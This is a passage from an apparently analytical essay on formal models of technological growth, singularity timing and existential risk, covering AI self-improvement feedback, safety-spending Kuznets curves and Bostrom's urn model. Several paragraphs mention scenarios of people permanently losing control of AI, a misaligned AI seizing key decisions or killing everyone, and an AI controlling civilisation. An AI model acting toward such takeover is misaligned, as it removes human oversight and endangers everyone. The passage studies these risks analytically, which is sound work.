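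The failed dates are good evidence against that particular curve but weaker evidence for the S-curve, which Modis says fitted the past about equally well except at the most recent point. His verdict also depends on which events he counts as milestones. He says that nothing since the 1990s compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, but someone else might include the AI systems of the 2020s. People may need decades to recognise a milestone, which would make any recent period look empty. The older part of the list could have the opposite bias, since people know recent centuries in more detail than the Stone Age and would find more milestones in them even if the true pace were constant.

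Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a series of S-curves to the history of AI. They found that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and projected a decline around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. But their main data are counts of well-known AI systems and research papers. These counts could fall even while each new system improved more than the last. In AISI's cyber tests, the length of the tasks that models could complete was still doubling every few months well after 2024.

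### Whether AI restores the feedback

Better technology once led to more people, who then had more ideas, but this feedback loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more people. If AI systems can do research, money can again buy more researchers, far faster than population growth can supply them.

In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), people design AI at first, and its level *A* grows at a rate proportional to human intelligence *I*. Because *I* is fixed, growth is exponential. When *A* reaches *I*, AI takes over the design work, so the growth rate becomes proportional to *A* itself and *b* becomes 1. If AI improves as fast as processor speed, which he has doubling every 18 months, the growth rate at the changeover is 46% a year. The formula for *t*\* then gives 1/0.46, or 2.2 years from the changeover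 to the singularity. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, it needs about ten years to catch up, which puts the singularity about twelve years from the start. Each tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by only five years.

The date is much more sensitive to *b*. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, AI grows as an exponential of an exponential and never reaches a singularity. He treats his numbers as illustrative because processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence. His model also leaves out chip factories, electricity and slow experiments. If AI made half of the work of research instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast, however much better the AI became, until someone automated the rest.

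A growth rate that keeps rising as AI improves would be evidence of feedback, but a single increase is not enough. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that the index began rising faster in 2024 but has climbed at a steady pace since. A new training method or a surge of investment could produce that pattern without any feedback. However, the index's units are a statistical convention, so a straight line on it does not prove that the underlying capability is growing at a constant percentage rate.

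Task length has more natural units, and AISI's estimate of its doubling time did shorten, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. On any hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. AISI's two estimates can't support that extrapolation, because the second is a revision of the first using much of the same data, not a measurement of the speed at a separate moment. A line through them would have reached zero in June 2026, and AI systems could not complete tasks of unlimited length that summer. Better data from 2026 would help, but the longest tasks in both AISI's and METR's tests are now too short to measure the best models, so the measurements run out in the period when a hyperbola would be pulling away from an exponential.

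AI companies can also look in their own research for feedback, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough for runaway growth. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry.

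These views can be reconciled, because feedback can exist and still be weak. If AI capability were now doubling every year, its continuous growth rate would be 69% a year. With *b* equal to 1, the singularity would be 17 months away. With *b* equal to 0.05, it would be 29 years away, and growth would be only 12% faster after a tenfold improvement in capability. Current measurements count against strong feedback, but they could easily miss a change that small. Growth could also transform the world without a singularity. Davidson's threshold for explosive economic growth is 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, and growth at a constant 30% would be ordinary exponential growth.

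### From a growth singularity to existential risk

Even if a singularity in technology were proven, its effect on existential risk would depend on how the hazard rate responds to technology. Suppose technology follows 1/(*t*\* − *t*) and the hazard is proportional to technology raised to a power α. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if α is 1, but raises it by only 41% if α is 0.5, perhaps because defences improve as well.

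Let *h*₀ be the hazard at time 0. Then

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ (*t*\*/(*t*\* − *t*))^α

The hazard becomes infinite at *t*\* for any positive α. The cumulative risk need not. For α below 1, integrating from 0 to *t*\* gives

*H* = *h*₀*t*\*/(1 − α)

which is finite. At α equal to 1, the integral up to time *t* is *h*₀*t*\* ln(*t*\*/(*t*\* − *t*)), which grows without limit as *t* approaches *t*\*. It grows faster still for larger α. Catastrophe before the singularity is therefore certain only if the hazard rises at least in proportion to technology.

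As an illustration, the table starts in 2026 with Ord's 0.18% a year and puts the singularity 21 years later, at Roodman's median date.

| α | Chance of catastrophe up to one year before *t*\* | Up to one day before | Up to *t*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 100% | 100% |

With α equal to 1, humanity would still have a 71% chance of surviving until one day before the singularity. The formula makes catastrophe certain only because of the last 24 hours, when technology would have to grow more than it had in all of history. No real technology could do that, so the formula must fail earlier, and the actual risk depends on when it fails. With α equal to 2, the predicted danger depends less on when the formula fails, because the chance of catastrophe passes 50% a year before the singularity.

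The threshold of 1 for α applies only to the simple hyperbola, where *b* is 1. More generally, technology grows as 1/(*t*\* − *t*)^(1/*b*), and cumulative risk stays finite only if α is below *b*. Roodman's curve for world output has a *b* of 0.56, so for cumulative risk to stay finite, the hazard could rise only a little faster than the square root of output.

Nobody has measured α, and rough estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Ord's estimates imply that the yearly hazard rises tenfold over the 97 years between the midpoints of his two periods. If world output grows at 3% a year over that time, it rises about 18-fold, and α is ln 10/ln 18, or 0.8. If output grows at 5% a year, α is 0.49. On Roodman's curve, catastrophe is certain if α is 0.8 but not if it is 0.49.

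A finite total up to *t*\* also doesn't count the hazard after that date, which would still have to fall for long-run survival. If safety improves as societies get richer, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period by making the hazard fall sooner.

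## Modelling safety spending: when risk rises and then falls

Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard rate eventually falls, yet many of its causes have been rising. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the rate will fall if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering that science can both save lives and take them. Some would limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the rest would perish. Parfit and Ord have also suggested that humanity is living through such a period.

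The hypothesis needs a reason for the trend to reverse. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that people who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk now also depends on how soon the risk will fall, and how far. Thorstad supposes that the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, and that someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth as much as 160 extra centuries of human life at today's value. If the risk drops only to 0.1%, his formula gives 16 centuries (his text mistakenly gives 160 for this case). If the period lasts fifty centuries,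 the cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly die out later anyway. The later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person has almost no chance of surviving whatever they spend.

### Safety as something richer societies buy

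The most developed argument that existential risk could rise and then fall comes from economics. As a poor country industrialises, its pollution rises. Once its people are richer, they may care less about extra consumption and more about clean air, so pollution falls. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. The existential risk Kuznets curve applies the same idea to humanity's survival.

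Aschenbrenner developed the first model of it alone, in a 2019 draft that became a working paper in 2020. His economy has one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety, which includes everything from laboratory protection to arms treaties. Each sector has its own workers and scientists. The hazard rate is

*h* = δ̄ *C*^ε *H*^(−β)

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. A larger ε makes consumption more dangerous, and a larger β makes safety more effective.

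If a fixed share of people work on safety, *C* and *H* grow at the same rate, and each time both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). The hazard therefore rises if ε is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. But as people get richer, they move more workers and scientists into safety. If ε is only moderately larger than β, this shift eventually makes the rising hazard fall. If ε is much larger and new research quickly becomes less productive, no allocation of workers prevents an eventual catastrophe.

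### The 2024 model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the two sectors with a simpler choice. *A* is the level of technology, which they equate with the most that people could consume. People keep a share *x* of this and give up the rest for safety, so actual consumption is *C* = *Ax*. They might give up consumption by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky way of making something. The hazard rate is

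*h* = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. α determines how much technology raises the hazard when *x* stays the same. If α is 1, doubling technology doubles the hazard. β determines how much giving up consumption lowers it. If β is 2, giving up half of possible consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter.

The model requires β to be above 1, so that safety has diminishing returns. With β equal to 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the second tenth removes a further 17%.

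It also requires β to be larger than α. Suppose technology doubles and people spend the entire gain on safety, so that they consume as much as before. Then *x* halves, and the hazard is multiplied by 2^(α−β). The hazard halves if α is 1 and β is 2, but rises by 41% if α is 2 and β is 1.5. In the second case, people could prevent catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

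### When the planner starts paying for safety

A single planner chooses *x* at every moment to maximise people's expected well-being over time. The planner discounts the future, by 2% a year in the simulation, so well-being a century from now counts about 14% as much as well-being today. The planner therefore has no special concern for distant generations.

The value of one more unit of consumption is *C*^(−γ), where *C* is the current level of consumption and γ measures how quickly that value falls as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption reduces the value of an extra unit to 35% of what it was.

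The planner compares the benefit of 1% more consumption with the danger it brings. The benefit is proportional to *C* × *C*^(−γ), or *C*^(1−γ). But raising *x* by 1% also raises the hazard by about β%, and the expected loss from this is proportional to β*hV*, where *V* is the value the planner puts on humanity's future.

While people are poor, the benefit is larger than the cost. The planner spends nothing on safety, *x* stays at 1, and the hazard is δ̄*A*^α. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the hazard therefore grows at α*g*. As people get richer, the cost rises relative to the benefit until the two are equal. From then on the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep them equal:

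*C*^(1−γ) = β*hV*, and therefore *h* = *C*^(1−γ) / (β*V*)

This equation shows why long-run survival requires γ to be above 1. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit however much people consume, so *V* has one too. In the long run, consumption grows at (β − α)*g*/(β + γ − 1) and the hazard falls exponentially at γ − 1 times that rate, so cumulative risk is finite.

If γ is 1, an extra 1% of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people, while *V* grows linearly over time. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, *V* grows only as fast as the benefit of extra consumption, so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

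Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics. Economists infer such values from choices like how much people save or how long they work. Nobody has observed how people trade consumption against the survival of humanity, let alone at incomes several times higher than today's.

### The simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is 2024.

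| Parameter | Value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| γ | 1.5 | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Growth of technology, *g* | 2% a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| *A* in 1949 | 2 | Makes a year of life in 2024 worth four years of average consumption |
| δ̄ | 0.00012 | Together with α and β, puts the hazard in 2024 at about 0.1% a year and the peak near 2049 |
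| α | 1 | As for δ̄; also makes the rise easy to see |
| β | 2 | As for δ̄; also makes the fall easy to see |

The hazard in 1949 is 0.00012 × 2, or 0.024% a year. It grows by 2% a year to 0.024% × e^1.5, or 0.11%, in 2024, and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049. Under these parameters, a year of life is worth 0.8 years of consumption in 1949, 4 in 2024 and 5.7 in 2049. The planner eventually starts paying to protect life because its value rises in this way.

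The next table gives the path over five centuries. The figures after 2049 are approximate, calculated from the model's equations.

| Year | Hazard per year | Share of possible consumption that people keep | Consumption (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.024% | 100% | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 0.11% | 100% | 1 |
| 2049 | 0.18% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 2149 | 0.11% | 29% | 3.5 |
| 2249 | 0.07% | 8% | 7.6 |
| 2449 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 37 |

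The simulated chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, close to the result of a rough hand calculation. Between 2024 and 2049, cumulative risk rises by (0.00177 − 0.00108)/0.02, or 0.035. After the peak, the formula gives a long-run decline in the hazard of 0.5 × (1/2.5) × 2%, or 0.4% a year. Falling at that rate from 0.177%, the hazard adds another 0.00177/0.004, or 0.44. The total of about 0.48 gives a 62% chance of survival. The simulation's figure is slightly higher because *V* is still growing after 2049, so the planner cuts the hazard a little faster at first.

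The hazard rises by 2% a year but eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so the rise of the first hundred years takes five hundred years to undo. About nine-tenths of the cumulative risk from 2024 onwards comes after the peak. The hazard would take more than twelve centuries to fall from its peak to 0.1% per century, the middle of the three levels Thorstad considers for the safe period. The model therefore supports a time of perils, but a much longer one than the phrase suggests. Humanity has a good chance of surviving it because the hazard peaks at about 16% per century and then keeps falling. At Thorstad's constant 20% per century, the chance of surviving twelve centuries would be only 7%.

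Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the model's parameters to give a hazard of 0.1% in 2024 and a peak around 2049, so neither is a finding. The hazard figure comes from the Stern Review, a 2007 British government report on the economics of climate change, and they chose the date of the peak to make the graph clear. The 65% depends on all of these choices. The model's findings are that a planner can reverse the trend and that γ and β determine how fast the hazard then falls.

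The simulation also shows no safety spending before 2049, which is wrong. Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk by 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. In an alternative version, they assume that the first small sacrifices are extremely effective. Safety spending then begins early and the hazard rises and falls smoothly, while its long-run rate of decline stays the same.

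Even so, the planner soon sacrifices far more than governments have ever tried. In the basic simulation, people give up about 12% of possible consumption within ten years of the peak. That would be over $8 trillion a year at current world consumption of about $72.5 trillion. Ord's $100 million is just over one-millionth of world consumption.

### Why faster growth lowers the total risk

If technology will eventually make the world safer, reaching that point sooner means spending less time in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

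cumulative risk = ∫ *h*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The denominator is the speed at which technology advances. If that speed doubles, humanity stays at each level of technology for half as long and faces half the risk there. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety before the extra wealth arrives.

In one example, technology in 2024 jumps forward by ten years. The hazard immediately rises from 0.1% to 0.12% a year, so people at the time would think the jump had made the world more dangerous. But humanity skips a decade that would have added 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or 0.011, to cumulative risk, so its chance of long-run survival rises by 0.7 percentage points.

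If technology instead stayed at its 2024 level, the hazard would remain at about 0.1% a year, and a constant hazard at this level makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Slower growth can also make catastrophe certain. With these parameters, if technology grew in proportion to a power of time, *t*^*k*, humanity would have a chance of long-run survival only if *k* were above 5, so linear growth would not be enough.

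Over shorter periods, stopping looks better. Freezing technology in 2024 would give about a 10% chance of catastrophe over the following century, compared with 14% if growth continued, and the cumulative risk would stay lower until roughly 2300. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore accept the model and still prefer a halt, if they were willing to give up the extra consumption.

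The argument for faster growth applies only when safety policy speeds up along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technology, since faster growth lowers the risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They treat the danger from the act of inventing something separately, and faster growth can raise or lower that danger.

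A more patient planner would also reduce the risk. Late in the simulation, halving the discount rate would lower the hazard by 43%, while doubling the level of technology would lower it by only 13%. With these parameters, persuading people to care more about the future would therefore reduce risk more than growth would, though growth helps even if nobody's values change.

### Thorstad's objections

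Thorstad says the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts that it works. In the 2020 model, consumption causes the risk. That fits climate change, because burning fuel produces emissions. But people who think existential risk is high worry more about AI and engineered pandemics, where the danger comes from advances in technology. Thorstad argues that technology can't simply replace consumption in the formula, because the economy uses technology to produce both consumption and safety. Results proved for consumption may therefore not carry over.

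Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in a footnote to the 2024 paper, that they believe the new model withstands this criticism. Technology now appears in the hazard formula directly. However, substituting *x* = *C*/*A* gives

*h* = δ̄ *A*^(α−β) *C*^β

Since β is larger than α, better technology makes the world safer at any fixed level of consumption, and the hazard rises only when people use new technology to consume more. But a published recipe for a deadly virus doesn't become less dangerous because people consume less. The model allows them to spend what they save on vaccines and early detection, but this makes them safer only if it lowers the hazard faster than new technology raises it. The reply answers Thorstad's point about where technology belongs in the formula, but not his doubt about whether safety can keep up with new technology.

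He gives an example of safety research that might increase risk. With today's technology, adding workers could not protect the Earth from a large asteroid, so full protection would require new ways of deflecting asteroids. But these methods could also push an asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord and others think developing them might add more danger than it removes. In the terms of the 2024 model, safety measures that create new hazards make β smaller, and catastrophe becomes unavoidable if β is no larger than α.

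Trammell and Aschenbrenner have some evidence that β is large. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over a decade would reduce that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. By their estimate, giving up 0.064% of world consumption would remove at least 5.4% of the risk, which implies a β of about 87 or more. If β stayed that high, the hazard in the simulation would eventually fall by nearly 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

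But the estimate rests on judgements about measures nobody has tried at that scale. It also covers the cheapest measures, whereas long-run survival depends on what further spending can achieve once those are in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the estimate doesn't show whether β stays constant. If such cheap protection is available and governments haven't bought it, that is evidence against the assumption that they spend the right amount.

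### Many governments and imperfect knowledge

Thorstad also disputes that assumption. A country that pays to reduce existential risk receives only part of the benefit, so each country would prefer to leave the spending to others. Politicians also face elections every few years, and people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume good policy. They cite Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from optimal, even by the standards of a government that cares little about the distant future.

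Replacing the planner with twenty equal countries gives an estimate of how much this matters. Each country chooses its own safety spending and counts only the benefit to its own people, so *V* in the planner's equation becomes *V*/20. With the other parameters unchanged, the countries start paying for safety around 2158, more than a century later than the single planner. By then the hazard has reached about 1.6% a year. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards falls from 65% to about 2%.

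The hazard still rises and then falls in this version, and long-run survival remains possible. A Kuznets curve is therefore not very reassuring by itself, since the same shape can come with good or terrible odds of survival. Real countries might do better than the twenty in the model by signing treaties, or worse, because the calculation leaves out military competition, in which a country gains by adopting dangerous technology before its rivals.

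The planner also knows exactly how dangerous technology is. If δ̄ were ten times higher than in the simulation, a planner who knew this would have started paying for safety in the 1980s, and the chance of survival from 2024 onwards would still be a little under half. A planner who believed the original figure would choose the original spending, so cumulative risk would be ten times as high and the chance of survival would be about 1%. Expert estimates of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so real governments could easily make a mistake of that size.

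α and β might also change over time. Today's safety measures could be weak compared with future ones, in which case an analyst who measured both numbers perfectly now would be too pessimistic. Or the next technology could be one that no amount of spending makes safe. The model replaces a long list of particular technologies with two constants, which makes it possible to solve but leaves out the order in which dangerous and protective inventions arrive.

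### Wisdom, space settlement and safe AI

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a young person who hasn't yet acquired virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom suggests that an optimist might expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad replies that these writers don't explain why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk by the large factor that the hypothesis needs.

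He doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, although some governments have appointed commissioners to represent future generations. He also reasons that a government with 5% of the world's population already takes a twentieth of the benefits of safety into account, so uniting the world would make those benefits count twenty times as much, which he considers orders of magnitude too little. Only India and China are that large, though he assumes that many countries are, so the factor would be higher for all the others.

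The calculation with twenty countries suggests that Thorstad underrates unity. In that example, the chance of survival rises from 2% to 65% solely because the decision-maker takes twenty times as much into account. So unity matters a great deal if spending can buy safety. It would still not produce the quick drop to a very low hazard that Thorstad is looking for, and he is right that nobody has explained how the world would achieve unity.

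Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle other planets. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other way to survive in the long run, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. Asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, so removing it would lower his estimate of total risk only from 16.67% to 16.66%.

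Whether settlements would protect against man-made risks depends on whether a disaster could reach all of them. If two self-sufficient planets each had an independent 20% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 4%. If half of each planet's risk came from disasters that strike both, that chance would be about 11%. Thorstad thinks hostile AI or a group able to release a deadly pathogen could probably reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would have more time to prepare, but people will not build those for many millennia. Some authors think expansion into space would increase the risk by causing wars.

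AI could end the time of perils much sooner. Bostrom has suggested that it might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in both versions of his paper because it raises too many difficult questions to settle there. That leaves a large gap in his case, since Ord attributes more than half of the total risk to AI, and many people who expect the danger to pass think AI will be the reason.

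If Ord's figures are right and the hazards are independent, surviving the arrival of AI would remove a 1 in 10 risk but still leave a risk of about 7.4% per century from everything else. To bring that down to 0.1%, AI would also have to make engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the remaining hazards about 74 times less dangerous. An entity that could do this would be the closest real equivalent of the single planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. But it would have that power whatever its aims, and if it did not value humanity's future, its control would itself be an existential catastrophe.

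## Modelling risk that comes from each new invention

The first atomic test in 1945 raised two different dangers. One was that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and it passed within moments of the detonation. The other, that a government would use such bombs in a war, has lasted ever since. In 2014 Bostrom called the first kind step risk, which comes from developing or introducing a new technology, and the second kind state risk, which persists for as long as a dangerous technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk".

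Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation of the Kuznets curve treats all man-made risk as state risk. Under that assumption, faster growth lowers total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. But if the danger comes from inventing something, people can't avoid it by inventing that thing sooner.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39. If all the risk were transition risk, taking 36 months instead, without learning anything more about safety, would leave the chance of losing control at 75%. If it were all state risk, the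 cumulative risk would double and the chance would rise to 94%. A complete pause would stop the transition risk for as long as the pause lasted, but the models already in use would still be dangerous.

### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey ball is one that does both good and harm, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but nobody knows how many the urn contains.

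Let *q* be the probability that any one draw is ruinous. The chance of surviving *n* draws is

*S* = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If people make *m* inventions a year, the annual hazard is −*m* ln(1 − *q*), or about *mq* when *q* is small. Suppose that *q* is 1 in 10,000 and that people make ten important inventions a year. The hazard is then 0.1% a year, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000 inventions, which take a century. If the pace doubles, the hazard doubles to 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving those 1,000 inventions is still 90%, but they now arrive within 50 years. The chance of surviving a century falls to 82%, because the century now contains 2,000 inventions.

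Cumulative risk is about *q*, the risk from each invention, times the number of inventions. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk over the next hundred years, but not the total risk if people eventually make all the same inventions. Long-run survival requires that people stop inventing or that later inventions become safer. If *q* halved with every 1,000 inventions, humanity would have an 87% chance of surviving all of them.

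The absence of a black ball since 1945 only weakly constrains *q*. At ten inventions a year, 81 years contain 810 draws, so the 5% rule applied earlier to nuclear war gives an upper limit of 0.37% per draw, or 3.7% a year. As with near misses, counting more inventions would not change the yearly limit.

The formula also treats a black ball as instantly fatal, but in Bostrom's own example it is not. He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Civilisation would then have ended because people used them, not because someone discovered them, and the discovery could not have been undone. A draw like that creates a lasting state risk. If it added five percentage points to the annual risk, humanity would have an even chance of surviving 14 years, during which it might find a defence.

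### Harmful inventions that accumulate

David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is a variant of the urn model in which moderately harmful inventions accumulate and together make civilisation fragile enough to collapse, even if no black ball is drawn.

In a simple version of the model, every invention permanently adds a small amount *c* to the annual hazard. At *m* inventions a year, the annual hazard after *t* years is *cmt* and the cumulative hazard is *cmt*²/2. If *c* is one in a million, ten inventions a year would raise the annual hazard to 0.1% after a century, and the chance of catastrophe during that century would be 4.9%. If the pace doubled, the first 1,000 inventions would take only 50 years, and the chance of catastrophe in that time would fall to 2.5%. But the annual hazard would reach 0.2% by the end of the century, and the chance of catastrophe over the full century would be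 9.5%.

If people stop inventing, the hazard falls to zero in the urn model but stays the same in the accumulating version, where people can reduce it only by withdrawing old inventions or making them safer.

Fragility could grow faster than this if it comes from technologies depending on one another. If each pair of inventions added a small hazard, doubling the number of inventions would roughly quadruple the total hazard. With a constant pace of invention, that is still slower than exponential growth.

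### How much risk growth is worth

If a society knows that each invention might destroy it, it can choose to stop inventing. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice with his "Russian roulette" model in *Life and Growth* (2016) and returned to it in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the models in the two papers are essentially the same. In both, a given percentage increase in technology carries a fixed risk, however quickly people achieve it.

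This set-up does not explain why risk rose after 1945. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, and each percentage increase is equally dangerous, the hazard is constant. Under transition risk, the hazard can rise only if technology grows faster or each increase becomes more dangerous.

The decision to stop depends on how much people value their lives compared with their consumption. Suppose each 1% rise in consumption brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a year of life is worth *v* years of consumption. For every later year, people gain 1% of a year's consumption from the rise, and their expected loss from the risk is 0.1% × *v* of a year's consumption. Growth is therefore worth the risk only while *v* is below 10.

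In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, *v* was 4 in 2024. It rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If *c* now stands for consumption relative to today's,

*v* = (4 + 1/(γ − 1)) × *c*^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1)

or 4 + ln *c* when γ is 1. The right-hand half of the table shows when *v* reaches 10. The left-hand half covers a different choice, a single gamble that either ends civilisation or permanently raises consumption. All the inputs are illustrative.

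| γ | Largest one-off risk worth taking for ten times the consumption | For unlimited consumption | Consumption when growth stops being worth the risk (today = 1) | Total risk taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 100% | Never | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 403 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% | 4 | 13% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 2.2 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 1.5 | 4.2% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the total risk that society should accept from 45% to 7.6%, even though the technology is just as dangerous. With γ at 3, people would accept hardly any more risk for infinite wealth than for a tenfold rise in wealth, because they would already have almost everything that money can give them. So two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to build it.

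The one-off gambles also assume that refusing means giving up the extra consumption for good. If waiting ten years would safely bring the same tenfold rise, then with γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 2% a year, the largest acceptable risk falls from 25% to 4.6%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it falls to 0.25%. Much of the case for taking a large risk soon therefore depends on having no safer way to reach the same wealth.

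The prospect of longer lives can raise the acceptable level of risk more than the prospect of greater wealth does. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* reports that Jones makes an exception to his caution if AI could help people live longer. Someone with 40 years left, who discounts the future by 2% a year, should accept up to a 31% risk of catastrophe for another 40 years of life, even with no extra consumption. This figure doesn't depend on γ, because the gamble only trades years of life against each other. It leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe.

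Jones's 2016 paper also includes a model in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In that model, richer societies put more of their effort into safety, which gives them an alternative to stopping invention altogether.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. They expect such an AI to take over the most important decisions irreversibly. Output growth could then approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year. A misaligned AI might kill everyone immediately, which would be a transition risk. It might instead do so years later, after gaining a new capability, which makes the period after the takeover a state risk.

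Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic degree of risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse the technology if some risk remained. This reverses only if well-being is assumed to be able to grow without limit, which is also the difference between the γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 rows above. In a rough calculation with γ at 1.5 and *v* at 4, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth 3.9% of consumption in every future year, or about $2.8 trillion a year at today's level.

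In one of their cases, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

*h* = *a* + *b* ln *C*

If consumption *C* grows exponentially at rate *g*, its logarithm rises by *g* every year, so the hazard also rises by a constant amount each year. A hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and gains 0.1 percentage points each time consumption doubles would reach 0.39% after a century of 2% growth, or 3% after a century of 20% growth. If the hazard were instead proportional to consumption, 20% growth would push it above 100% a year within 35 years.

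Under the logarithmic assumption, even hyperbolic growth that reaches a singularity in 21 years would bring only a 5% chance of catastrophe before that date. But long-run survival is still impossible if growth continues. Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard with an upper limit. This hazard eventually becomes nearly constant, so it rules out long-run survival too.

### When experiments happen at the same time

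Jones's models and the urn assume that two experiments carry the same risk whether people run them at the same time or one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of experiments are a virology laboratory working at the frontier and a new AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. Simultaneous experiments could be more dangerous if the same inspectors have too many to check, or less dangerous if one warning system covers them all.

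They allow for both by adding the speed of technological progress, *s*, to their hazard formula:

*h* = δ̄ *A*^α *s*^ζ *x*^β

For a given level of technology *A* and share *x* of possible consumption that people keep, doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Humanity also passes through each level of technology in half the time, so the risk at each level is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

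| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Risk at each level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| 1 (the urn and Jones's models) | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

If people do nothing in response, faster progress therefore raises total risk when ζ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a planner is already spending on safety, this threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 for the values in their simulation, because extra danger leads the planner to spend more. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed of progress would then cut the risk at each level of technology by about a third instead of doubling it.

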